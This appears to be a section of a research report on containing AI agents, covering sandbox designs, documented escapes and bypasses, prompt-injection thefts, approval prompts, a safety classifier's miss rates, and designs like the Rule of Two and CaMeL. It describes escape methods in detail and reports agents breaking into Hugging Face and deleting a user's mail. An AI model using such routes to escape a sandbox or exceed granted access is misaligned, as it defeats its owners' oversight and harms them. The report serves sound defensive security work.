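The Hugging Face case depends least on one party's account. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behavior and published their own report. Hugging Face had also described the intrusion on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible, so it had no reason then to protect or blame OpenAI. Both companies say the agents got in through flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets, then used stolen credentials to spread through its internal systems.

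## Tests of sandboxing

The agents that broke into Hugging Face started in a sandbox and left it through a package server they had permission to use. Most personal agents run with less isolation, and OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. Most sandbox failures in 2026 came from mistakes that engineers could fix. Other failures keep recurring in new forms because someone outside the sandbox has to use what the agent produces.

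### Four kinds of isolation

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the computer the agent shares with other software. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and devices.

The lightest kind of sandbox restricts one process and any programs it starts. Claude Code does this with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) says that commands in this sandbox can read files but can write only in the project folder, and have no network access by default. Since the agent could then run most commands without asking, users saw 84% fewer approval prompts. However, Anthropic notes in its documentation that the built-in sandbox covers only commands, while the agent's file tools and add-ons run directly on the computer. Anthropic also offers a preview of a tool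 that applies the same restrictions to the whole agent. In Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found a rule that covered the file tool but not commands.

A container gives programs their own view of files, processes and the network, but the programs still run on the host computer's kernel. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that many open-source agents rely on ordinary Docker containers for speed and compatibility. The program gVisor strengthens a container by handling many of the requests that would otherwise go to the host's kernel. Claude runs code for claude.ai users in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers.

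A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor gives it a share of the real hardware. To escape the VM, an agent has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or in one of the VM's connections to the host, such as a shared folder. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, runs code in a VM on the user's computer because many of its users can't judge whether a command is safe. Anthropic first put the whole agent inside the VM, but any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. It later moved the agent loop outside, so that only the code runs inside the VM.

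A separate computer offers the strongest isolation. A cloud session gives the owner much the same isolation, although the agent runs in a VM on the provider's hardware.

| Isolation | What the agent shares with the owner's computer | Cost in speed and convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Kernel, and all files that the rules allow | Almost no delay, but someone must maintain the rules |
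| Container | Kernel, and any folders the owner connects | Short start-up, and tools need installing again inside |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, hypervisor, and any connected folders and devices | Slower start-up and more memory, and the owner's security software can't see inside |
| Separate computer | Accounts, and perhaps a home or office network | A second machine or a cloud service, and the owner has to move files back and forth |

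Some of these drawbacks are shrinking. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers. One describes a system that isolates an agent's third-party components from one another with less than 30% overhead on most requests. Another describes a system that can save or restore a sandbox's state in under ten milliseconds, which makes it practical to undo an agent's mistakes. Buyers still have little basis for choosing between isolation and permission systems, because researchers have almost never compared the two in the same test.

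### Why a sandbox has to limit both files and connections

An egress filter controls which outside addresses the agent can send data to, but to be effective it also needs limits on where the agent can write files. An agent that can write anywhere could change a startup file, which the computer later runs outside the sandbox, where the filter doesn't apply. It could also edit another program's settings to make that program send data to the attacker. NVIDIA gives both as reasons to block writes outside the project folder.

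Limits on file access also need a network filter, because without one the agent can send out anything it is allowed to read. For a coding agent, that includes the source code it is working on.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the model can't replace these controls. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. It had little reason to suspect the request, which came from its own user. Either a file limit covering the credentials or an egress filter blocking the address would have stopped the theft.

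Credentials are safest outside the sandbox, because every program in a sandbox can read a key stored there. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, from the cloud company Vercel, points out that a thief can keep using a copied key after the sandbox has closed. Vercel's firewall adds the key to a request as the request leaves the sandbox, and only for destinations that the owner has configured. Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the VM a temporary token with fewer rights. A hostile program can still misuse the access during the session, but it can't steal the key.

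### How well the barriers held

Anthropic reports that the standard parts of its sandboxes have been dependable. These include the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp, a Linux feature that limits the requests a program can make to the kernel. The part that failed was a network proxy its engineers had written. This supports the immaturity explanation, because the standard parts had survived years of attacks by skilled adversaries before anyone used them for agents.

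Independent tests have been less reassuring than Anthropic's account of its own products. Marchand and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, put models in containers with planted weaknesses and asked them to read a file outside the container. Each container ran inside a VM, so a model that escaped would still be confined. The weaknesses in the 18 tasks ranged from common configuration mistakes to kernel flaws.

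GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped the sandbox in about half of their runs. They did well on tasks involving configuration mistakes but never succeeded at the two hardest levels. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, solved every task at least once in five attempts. The researchers let it process up to 40 times as much text per attempt, which may explain part of the improvement. In all 14 of its failed runs, the sandbox had stopped responding.

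These results show that models can exploit known weaknesses, but not that they can escape a container without them. Careful configuration and timely updates would have removed the planted weaknesses. Marchand and colleagues still advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default, and cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor as a bare minimum.

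Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test of an ordinary VM that nobody had weakened on purpose. An engineer told an agent running GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from a VM on a Linux computer, and updated the software after each success:

1. The agent first built an attack on a kernel flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. The attempt crashed the host.
2. After an update, the agent combined two known flaws in a networking component. Their fixes had not reached the engineer's version of Linux.
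3. The engineer then rebuilt the VM software from the latest source code. The agent worked for about 12 hours and got out by combining four flaws, three of them previously unknown.

Trail of Bits counts three escapes, although the first attempt ended in a crash and the engineer only expected a revised version would have worked. The agent didn't escape from Firecracker, a VM system built to expose as little as possible to attackers, but it crashed the host there too.

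This was one engineer's experiment on one computer, with an agent that had been told to escape. It doesn't show how often agents would try to escape without being told to, though the Hugging Face intrusion makes it hard to assume that none would. The result also means that delaying updates is riskier. Owners who installed fixes weeks late used to be fairly safe from anyone who lacked the skill to build an attack, but an agent can now supply that skill in hours.

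Rashidi reports that contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a public contest, demonstrated vulnerabilities in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only manipulated the model and attacks on agents running without permission checks.

### Files that a trusted program runs later

Sandbox failures are hardest to patch when the agent obeys the sandbox's rules. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings by the security company Pillar in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In four of them, the agent wrote a file inside the project, as it was allowed to do, and a program outside the sandbox later ran the file or followed instructions in it. In one case, the program was a Cursor extension looking for the project's copy of the Python interpreter.

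Programming tools routinely act on project files, which specify how to build, test and check the code. Ari Marzouk's IDEsaster study found the same weakness in code editors.

The other three findings had different causes:

- **Allowing by default:** Antigravity's sandbox on macOS permitted everything that its developers hadn't thought to block.
- **Trusting a command's name:** Codex let a command skip approval because it normally only reads data, without checking for options that make it do more.
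- **Background services:** Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI let the agent contact Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox with greater rights.

Each of these has a fairly clear remedy, although lists of forbidden actions are hard to get right. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, of which between 69.0% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the method.

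Cursor and OpenAI patched their products, and the researchers received a reward for reporting a high-severity bug in Codex. Google praised both Antigravity reports but downgraded them because an attacker would first have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a hostile project. That requirement makes an attack less likely, but programmers routinely open strangers' projects.

A patch can stop one program from running one kind of file, but the problem remains because people use coding agents to produce files that other programs will run. For example, Anthropic warns in its documentation that if a sandboxed session can write to certain Claude Code settings files, it can leave behind instructions that run without a sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code. Anthropic's sandbox tool automatically blocks the riskiest files, but on Linux it lists these files when the session starts,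 so it doesn't cover projects the agent creates later. Anthropic therefore advises users to review what the agent has written after an unattended run.

Developers could close most of these routes by running the editor and its extensions in the same sandbox as the agent. The finished code still has to leave the sandbox to be useful, and its safety then depends on whoever reviews it.

An earlier group of flaws in Claude Code looks similar but had a lasting fix. Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a stranger's project could run commands as soon as someone opened it. Anthropic made the software wait for the user's answer. Nobody needs those settings to take effect earlier, so the fix didn't take away anything useful.

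### Data that gets past an egress filter

Egress filters usually check the destination of each connection against an approved list. In October 2026, the security startup AIR described a way around the filter in Vercel Sandbox, a product for running untrusted code. Smalley explains that the method exploits digital certificates, the files that computers use to prove their identity. An approved server that received a specially made certificate could then contact the attacker's server and pass data to it. The filter did not block this because the sandbox itself never connected to the attacker's server.

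AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw. According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time because it didn't yet know how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately comment to Smalley. Over the summer, Vercel had offered hackers rewards from a pool of $1 million for breaking its sandbox, including for getting data past the firewall without escaping the VM. AIR believes the flaw had existed for a long time, so it probably went unnoticed or unfixed during that challenge.

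Two other vendors' sandboxes had gaps in how they filtered name lookups, the requests that turn a web address into a numerical one. These gaps matter because the text of a lookup can carry data out of the sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records that Docker Sandboxes did not apply its list of approved destinations to lookups. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a similar gap in its Bedrock AgentCore service. According to VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*, AWS declined to change the code. It instead rewrote the documentation to say that the sandbox allows lookups, and recommended another mode to customers who need stricter isolation.

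Claude Code's sandbox also had a hole that could let data out. According to *Even Claude agrees*, Anthropic says it released a fix on March 31, three days before an outside researcher filed a report.

Vendors can patch the problem with lookups by applying the same list to them, as Vercel does. The certificate flaw is harder to fix because an approved server does the forwarding.

Data has also left Cowork's sandbox through Anthropic's own servers. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to work, so its filter allowed that address. A hostile file in a user's folder contained instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's service. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly," although it did not stop the upload.

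Anthropic fixed this by blocking requests to its service that don't carry the session's token. It concluded that approving an address gives the agent every function there, including uploads to other people's accounts. Anthropic could write this precise rule because it runs the service. An owner who approves a file-sharing site for a personal agent would usually find it much harder to limit the agent to one account. Each useful service that an owner approves therefore creates the same risk, even if the vendor has patched every known flaw in the filter.

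### Paths that change after the check

Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* describes the flaws that the company calls Claw Chain. Two of them had the same cause. OpenClaw's sandbox checked that a file was in a permitted folder and then opened the file in a separate step. Between the two steps, an attacker could replace the path with a link to a file elsewhere. One flaw let an attacker read files outside the sandbox, and the other, with a severity of 9.6 out of 10, let an attacker write to them.

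The third flaw let a program on the computer claim to act for the owner without OpenClaw checking the claim. The fourth could reveal passwords and keys because OpenClaw's command filter and the shell interpreted the same text differently, as in the bugs fixed in February. An attacker who could already run code in the sandbox could exploit three of the flaws separately, although the name suggests a sequence.

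Cyera reported the flaws on April 22, and the maintainers published fixes the next day. To fix the two path flaws, OpenClaw now keeps using the file it checked, even if the path changes afterwards. The ownership claim now depends on a server-issued token.

A patch of this kind fixes the flaw only in the operation it covers, so other file operations can still have it. In September, stack.watch listed a similar flaw in OpenClaw's sandbox. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* describes a related problem in Claude Code. A program in the sandbox could create a link to a place outside the project, and Claude Code's main process, which ran outside the sandbox, then followed the link when it wrote a file.

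The flaw recurs because programmers can repeat the same mistake with each new file operation. Developers could avoid most cases by running all file operations inside a container or VM, where a link to one of the owner's private files would not reach the file. This would not remove any ability the owner wanted the agent to have, so these failures fit the immaturity explanation well.

### A kernel flaw and the files on a Mac

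On July 23, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed an escape from Claude Cowork that they named SharedRoot. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the escape depended on two weaknesses. A flaw in the Linux kernel inside the VM let the agent become the VM's administrator. The administrator could then use a connection to the Mac's file system to access everything the logged-in user could, including passwords and keys. After the researchers connected one folder and sent one short message, the agent read and wrote files far outside that folder without asking permission. They estimated that the weaknesses had exposed about 500,000 Mac users.

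This conflicts with Anthropic's account from May that the VM can access only the user's chosen folder and a settings folder on the computer. Either Anthropic had overlooked the wider connection in that description or it had changed its design.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. The next version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem. Users who run it on their own Mac remain exposed unless they tighten several settings.

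Updating the kernel fixes the first weakness, but another kernel flaw could open the same route as long as the VM is connected to the whole file system. Giving the VM access to only the chosen folder would be a more lasting fix. It would probably inconvenience users little, since they have already chosen the folder they want Claude to work in.

Some kernel flaws also let a program escape a VM that has no such connection. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports on one in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, that let a guest take administrator control of the host. The agent in the Trail of Bits test attacked this flaw first. Patches fix individual kernel flaws, but more will appear because kernels are large and change constantly. A simpler VM system has fewer flaws to find, and running the VM on a separate computer keeps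 an escape from immediately reaching the owner's files.

Vendors and researchers don't always agree on what counts as an escape. The security company Armadin ran commands as administrator in Cowork's VM on Windows and switched off its network filter. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected the finding because the attacker must already be running code on the user's computer. Such an attacker can do a lot of damage without Cowork, but the VM may help them hide because the user's security software can't monitor activity inside it.

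### Misuse of access that the owner granted

A sandbox can keep an agent away from files and addresses it doesn't need, but it can't prevent misuse of the accounts and channels the owner wanted the agent to have. When OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email, it used the mailbox access she had given it, and it could have done the same from inside a perfect VM. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in the documentation for its own sandboxes. An agent with any network access can leak data it can read, and an agent with write access to a project can damage the code.

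Even running an agent on a separate computer doesn't protect the accounts it is signed in to. If someone gives an agent its own computer and signs in to their main email account on it, the files on their first computer are much safer, but a hostile email can still get the agent to forward private messages or write to the owner's colleagues. An egress filter has to allow the connection to the mail service, and it can't identify which messages the owner would have approved.

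Such misuse can also be hard to find afterwards. Anthropic warns that if hostile text causes an agent to send data through an approved service, the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

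## Permissions, human approval and limits on untrusted text

If a sandbox lets an agent send messages, it also lets the agent send messages that an attacker dictated. To prevent misuse of access that the agent is supposed to have, designers can narrow its permissions, ask a person to check each action, or limit what untrusted text can influence. Each of these measures reduces the danger but makes the agent somewhat less convenient or less useful.

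### Least privilege without a known task

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege: every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. For example, a program that prints invoices needs to read the invoices and use the printer. If it can do nothing else, an attacker who takes it over can't delete customer records.

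Unlike the programmer of invoice-printing software, an agent's owner usually doesn't know in advance which files it will open, because the model chooses its tools as it works, even when it follows a skill.

Vague requests add to the difficulty. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. A list of permitted actions would not have settled either case, because the users had asked for these types of action but had not specified which branches or job they meant.

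Many people respond by allowing nearly everything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that always allowed certain commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command, and another 43% who allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

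### Permissions for agents, tools, tasks and data

Designers can attach a permission to the whole agent, one tool, one task or a piece of data. Narrower permissions let an attacker do less, but designers have to specify them in more detail.

| Attached to | Example for an email agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It may read and send mail but not run commands | Hostile text can misuse the sending of mail during any task |
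| A tool | Sending requires approval, and reading doesn't | Another tool may have the same effect without the check |
| A task | For this request, it may read today's mail and write one note | Somebody has to work out the list from the request |
| A piece of data | Text from a stranger may appear in a summary but may not supply a recipient's address | The runtime has to track where every value came from |

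Setting permissions for the whole agent is simple and can stop a class of attacks, such as those that depend on running commands. But OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorized. An agent allowed to send email so that it can confirm appointments can also send the owner's tax return to a stranger.

An agent can get around permissions set on a single tool by using another. In the tests of coding agents, an agent that was blocked from writing a file with its file tool wrote it by running a command instead.

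Permissions for single tasks come closest to what Saltzer and Schroeder wanted. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes Progent, a system that uses a policy language to specify which tool calls the agent may make and prevents an attack from silently expanding that set. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent and nine other defenses against an automated attacker that rewrote its text after each attempt, based only on whether the attempt had worked. On an agent running the small model GPT-4o-mini, five of the defenses stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks, but the automated attacker found ways past four of these, all but Progent. PIGuard, a filter trained to recognize injections, went from stopping every attack to letting 28% succeed.

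The difference is probably because Progent doesn't have to recognize hostile text, though it needs a clear statement of what the agent should be doing. Ma and colleagues found that, across five models, most of the ten defenses either made agents much less useful or left them insecure.

### How people answer approval prompts

When no rule settles whether an action is acceptable, the agent can ask its owner. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely and asked the user to approve every file change, command and network connection. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed that users paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users approved about 93% of prompts in figures published in May 2026, and 97% in figures from August.

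Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. The high approval rate for single actions doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of those requests were probably harmless. The difference between the two rates suggests this more strongly, because users must at least have read the plans they rejected, though they may have rejected many for reasons unrelated to safety.

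Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in the session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Fatigue made a bad result worse, but it wasn't the main cause, because more than four in five testers approved the command while they were still fresh. Showing people fewer prompts would therefore help less than the term "approval fatigue" suggests.

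The testers had no files of their own at risk, so developers working on their own projects might do better. Anthropic also used the study to justify a change to its product. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers for approval prompts to be a dependable defense.

Anthropic's first remedy was the sandbox for Claude Code, which reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, according to its *Beyond permission prompts*. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often when it goes off track. This kind of supervision works only if someone is watching and understands what the agent is doing. Many owners of personal agents, like many users of Cowork, can't judge a command, and an always-on agent may need an answer while its owner is asleep.

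### A classifier in place of the person

Anthropic's second remedy, auto mode, gives most of these decisions to a classifier, a separate model that checks whether an action is safe. Since August 14, 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps.

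Auto mode lets harmless tools such as file search, and edits inside the project folder, run without a check. It ignores user rules broad enough to allow any program. Nearly all other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. An attacker therefore can't use those pages and files to give the classifier instructions, and a deceived agent can't use its explanations to justify a request.

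The classifier first makes a quick decision and leans toward blocking. If it would block the action, it reconsiders the case with more reasoning. Anthropic measured its errors in both directions on an early version:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
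| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The second step makes auto mode tolerable to use by cutting the share of harmless actions that are blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. An agent that took 200 harmless actions would be blocked about once instead of about 17 times. But the second step also makes the classifier miss more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate matters most because it comes from cases in which Claude had actually gone too far, but there were only 52 of these, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

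In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to shared code, and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since a short request often doesn't make clear what the user has agreed to.

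The classifier still did far better than the testers. It blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. However, Anthropic's comparison is with people who click through prompts. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of important changes to live systems.

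Later tests included deliberate attacks. The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic gave it more information about the user's project, it missed 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test is weak evidence of how much the classifier helped. The difference was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% when OpenAI's own automatic review was on.

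When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. It asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. As a result, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. The classifier is therefore a good replacement for users approving actions without paying attention, but an attacker can still get past it.

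### The Rule of Two

Some designers assume that an attacker will deceive the model, and restrict what can happen afterwards. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the simplest version. Within one session, an agent working without supervision may have at most two of these three properties:

- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate with the outside.

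The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also includes changing things, so it addresses sabotage as well as theft. Meta applies it to an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, which reads its owner's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The designers can prevent this by removing any one of the properties. Without A, Email-Bot reads only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends. Without B, it works in a test environment with no private data. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person must check each draft.

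An agent may also change its properties partway through a session, as long as it can't change back. For example, it could research something on the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before opening private files. Dongol's proof relies on a similar withdrawal of tools.

An agent that needs all three properties must have a person's approval or another reliable check. Relying on approval is the rule's weak point, because the evidence suggests that approval prompts work poorly. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning and that approval doesn't suit an agent working in the background. Checking the recipient and text of an email is probably easier than judging a command, so people may do better at that than Anthropic's testers did.

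Applying the rule per session is also a problem for personal agents, because their memory carries text from one session to the next. Such an agent could follow the rule in every session and still be attacked through text saved from an earlier one, unless its designers treat the memory as untrusted too. Messages from a trusted sender can also contain untrusted text, because the sender may forward a stranger's words or lose control of an account.

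Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. An agent that follows it can still make mistakes or include false information in a reply.

### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything

The Rule of Two removes an ability for a whole session. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 at Google DeepMind, lets an agent keep all its abilities but controls how untrusted text can affect their use. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent's work between two models.

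*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a small task. The user wants to tell Bob about a 3pm meeting, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel's messages.

1. **Planning:** One model sees the user's request and none of the messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the text.
2. **Running the plan:** Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the messages and labels them with where they came from and who may read them.
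3. **Reading:** A second model, which has no tools, receives the messages and returns an address. The software stores the address with a label showing that it came from untrusted text.
4. **Checking:** Before the software sends anything, a policy examines the tool, the values it would receive and their labels. The policy is a piece of ordinary code that either allows the call or refuses it.

Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel telling the agent to send out the company's passwords. The planning model never receives the message. The reading model does, and may be completely misled by it, but it can only return a value. No step in the program fetches passwords, so the attack fails no matter how persuasive the message is or how often the attacker tries.

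The attacker can still get the reading model to return a false address for Bob. A policy can use the labels to forbid messages to any address taken from untrusted text. This would stop the attack, but it would also block the message to the real Bob, because his address came from the same channel and has the same label.

CaMeL's guarantee also depends on the software tracking every value correctly, and its developers didn't prove that it does. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found several gaps in this tracking. For example, if a secret determines whether the program changes a variable, CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the change happens, although an unchanged value reveals the secret just as well. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s, and better engineering can fix it. Garby and colleagues built a system with computer-checked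 proofs that it prevents such leaks.

### The cost in completed tasks

Most measurements of how much these defenses reduce task completion use AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, chat, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with another when its policy checks were off, but only 37.5% with either model when they were on.

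With CaMeL's checks, no attack succeeded in any run that finished. Without them, only five of 622 attacks succeeded, because separating planning from reading stopped nearly all of them. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in the plan. Despite their overhead, the checks therefore stopped few additional attacks in this test. They would matter more against an attacker who changes the values used in a planned action, for instance by replacing the account number on an invoice.

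In one of the five successes, the plan itself undid the protection. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly, so the planning model wrote a program that had a branch for each tool and could carry out any instruction in the file. This gave the file's author control of the agent.

Estimates of CaMeL's usefulness vary widely. *ConfGuard* puts its score on AgentDojo at 77%. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), which mainly used GPT-4o-mini, reports 29.9%, compared with 70.1% for an unprotected agent. Choice of model explains some of this, since CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program without seeing the data. But TypeGuard, a separate system that checks the agent's programs against similar policies before they run, shows almost the same loss as in the banking test. Garby and colleagues report that it completed 15 of 21 chat tasks without its policies and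 eight with them. TypeGuard's developers explain that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit" and suggest asking the user to confirm those.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect because they normally look at it before every step. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write branches in advance for everything the screen might show. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. They report keeping up to 57% of the performance of leading models with five attempts per task. The protected version completed 28% of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, counting only first attempts. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

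The guarantee is also weaker when an agent works by clicking on a screen. A policy can govern a tool that sends email because its effect is clear, but a click can log in, delete data or open a hostile site depending on where it lands. Foerster and colleagues left out the policies for this reason. Without them, an attacker could place a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent would follow its planned branch for closing cookie notices and click through to the attacker's site.

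### Designs that lower the cost

Several systems from 2026 keep CaMeL's basic idea but try to complete more tasks. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, lets the planner allow a certain step to use untrusted data in advance. If the user asks for a payment to a friend whose bank details are on a website, the planner can approve that one use before the agent has seen the site, so an attacker can't get the planner to approve more. Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice CaMeL's rate. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

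The comparison somewhat favors Randori, which enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and 16 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. The declarations clearly help, though. Without them, the completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw keeps private data away from the model. When the agent opens an invoice, trusted software keeps the document and gives the model a short summary and a reference number. To send the invoice to a colleague, the model submits a request with the reference number, and the software approves that exact combination of sender, recipient and document. If the recipient changes after the approval, the software does not send the invoice. SecureClaw completed 60.8% of AgentDojo's tasks, about nine percentage points below an unprotected agent. Four of 629 attacks succeeded against SecureClaw, and none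 succeeded against CaMeL in the same study.

| Change | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's policy checks switched on (banking, GPT-5.2) | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| TypeGuard's policies switched on (chat) | 71.4% | 38.1% | 0 of 105 |
| Unprotected agent replaced by CaMeL (Ma and Schmid) | 70.1% | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Unprotected agent replaced by SecureClaw (Ma and Schmid) | 70.1% | 60.8% | 4 of 629 |

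These attacks came from a fixed set, so an attacker who studied SecureClaw might succeed more often. Its summaries still pass some untrusted text to the model, and its developers don't claim that its policies allow only actions the user wanted.

Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. If a plan could break a rule, for example by isolating a computer from the network without approval, the checker shows the planner how, and the planner tries again. The task can then still be completed if another plan is acceptable, and checking in advance avoids abandoning a task halfway through. Extending CaMeL to several cooperating agents seems to cause a fairly small further loss of completed tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that protecting a single agent already reduced the number of completed tasks substantially, and that protecting the messages between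 agents generally caused a smaller additional reduction.

An agent like OpenClaw is hard to retrofit because a single model reads everything and decides each step as it goes. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) points out that hostile text can influence such a model's decision without any of its words appearing in the result, and can do so in a later session through the agent's memory. Labels that follow copied text miss this influence. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, tries to trace it, but works on records of what the agent has already done, so it is more useful for investigating attacks than for stopping them.

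All these results come from research software running on benchmarks. Google has published code for CaMeL, and Microsoft has published code for FIDES, a related design, so developers can build on both. FIDES plans one step at a time, which suits tasks that are hard to plan in advance, but in Foerster and colleagues' screen-based tests it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

### Which requests an email agent could still carry out

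The Rule of Two and CaMeL would each stop the theft in the case of the agent that was asked to summarize its owner's morning mail and received a hidden instruction to copy a password file. Under the Rule of Two, the agent could read the mail but not run commands or send anything. Under CaMeL, the plan would contain only the steps for fetching and summarizing the mail. The owner would still get the summary, but the attacker could put misleading text in it, such as advice to install a program, so the owner shouldn't treat it as the agent's own opinion.

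Other requests are harder:

| Request | Under the Rule of Two | Under a design like CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarize this morning's mail" | Runs without approval | Runs without approval |
| "Tell Dana I'll be late" | Runs without approval if the session has read no untrusted mail | Runs without approval |
| "Reply to everyone who asked about Friday" | A person checks the replies, unless all the recipients are trusted | A person confirms the addresses, unless the policy accepts addresses from emails |
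| "Pay the plumber's invoice" | A person approves the payment | A person confirms the account number, unless it matches one the owner saved earlier |
| "Do whatever my accountant's email asks" | A person supervises, unless the owner trusts everything the agent reads | The planner can't write a useful plan without letting the email choose the actions |

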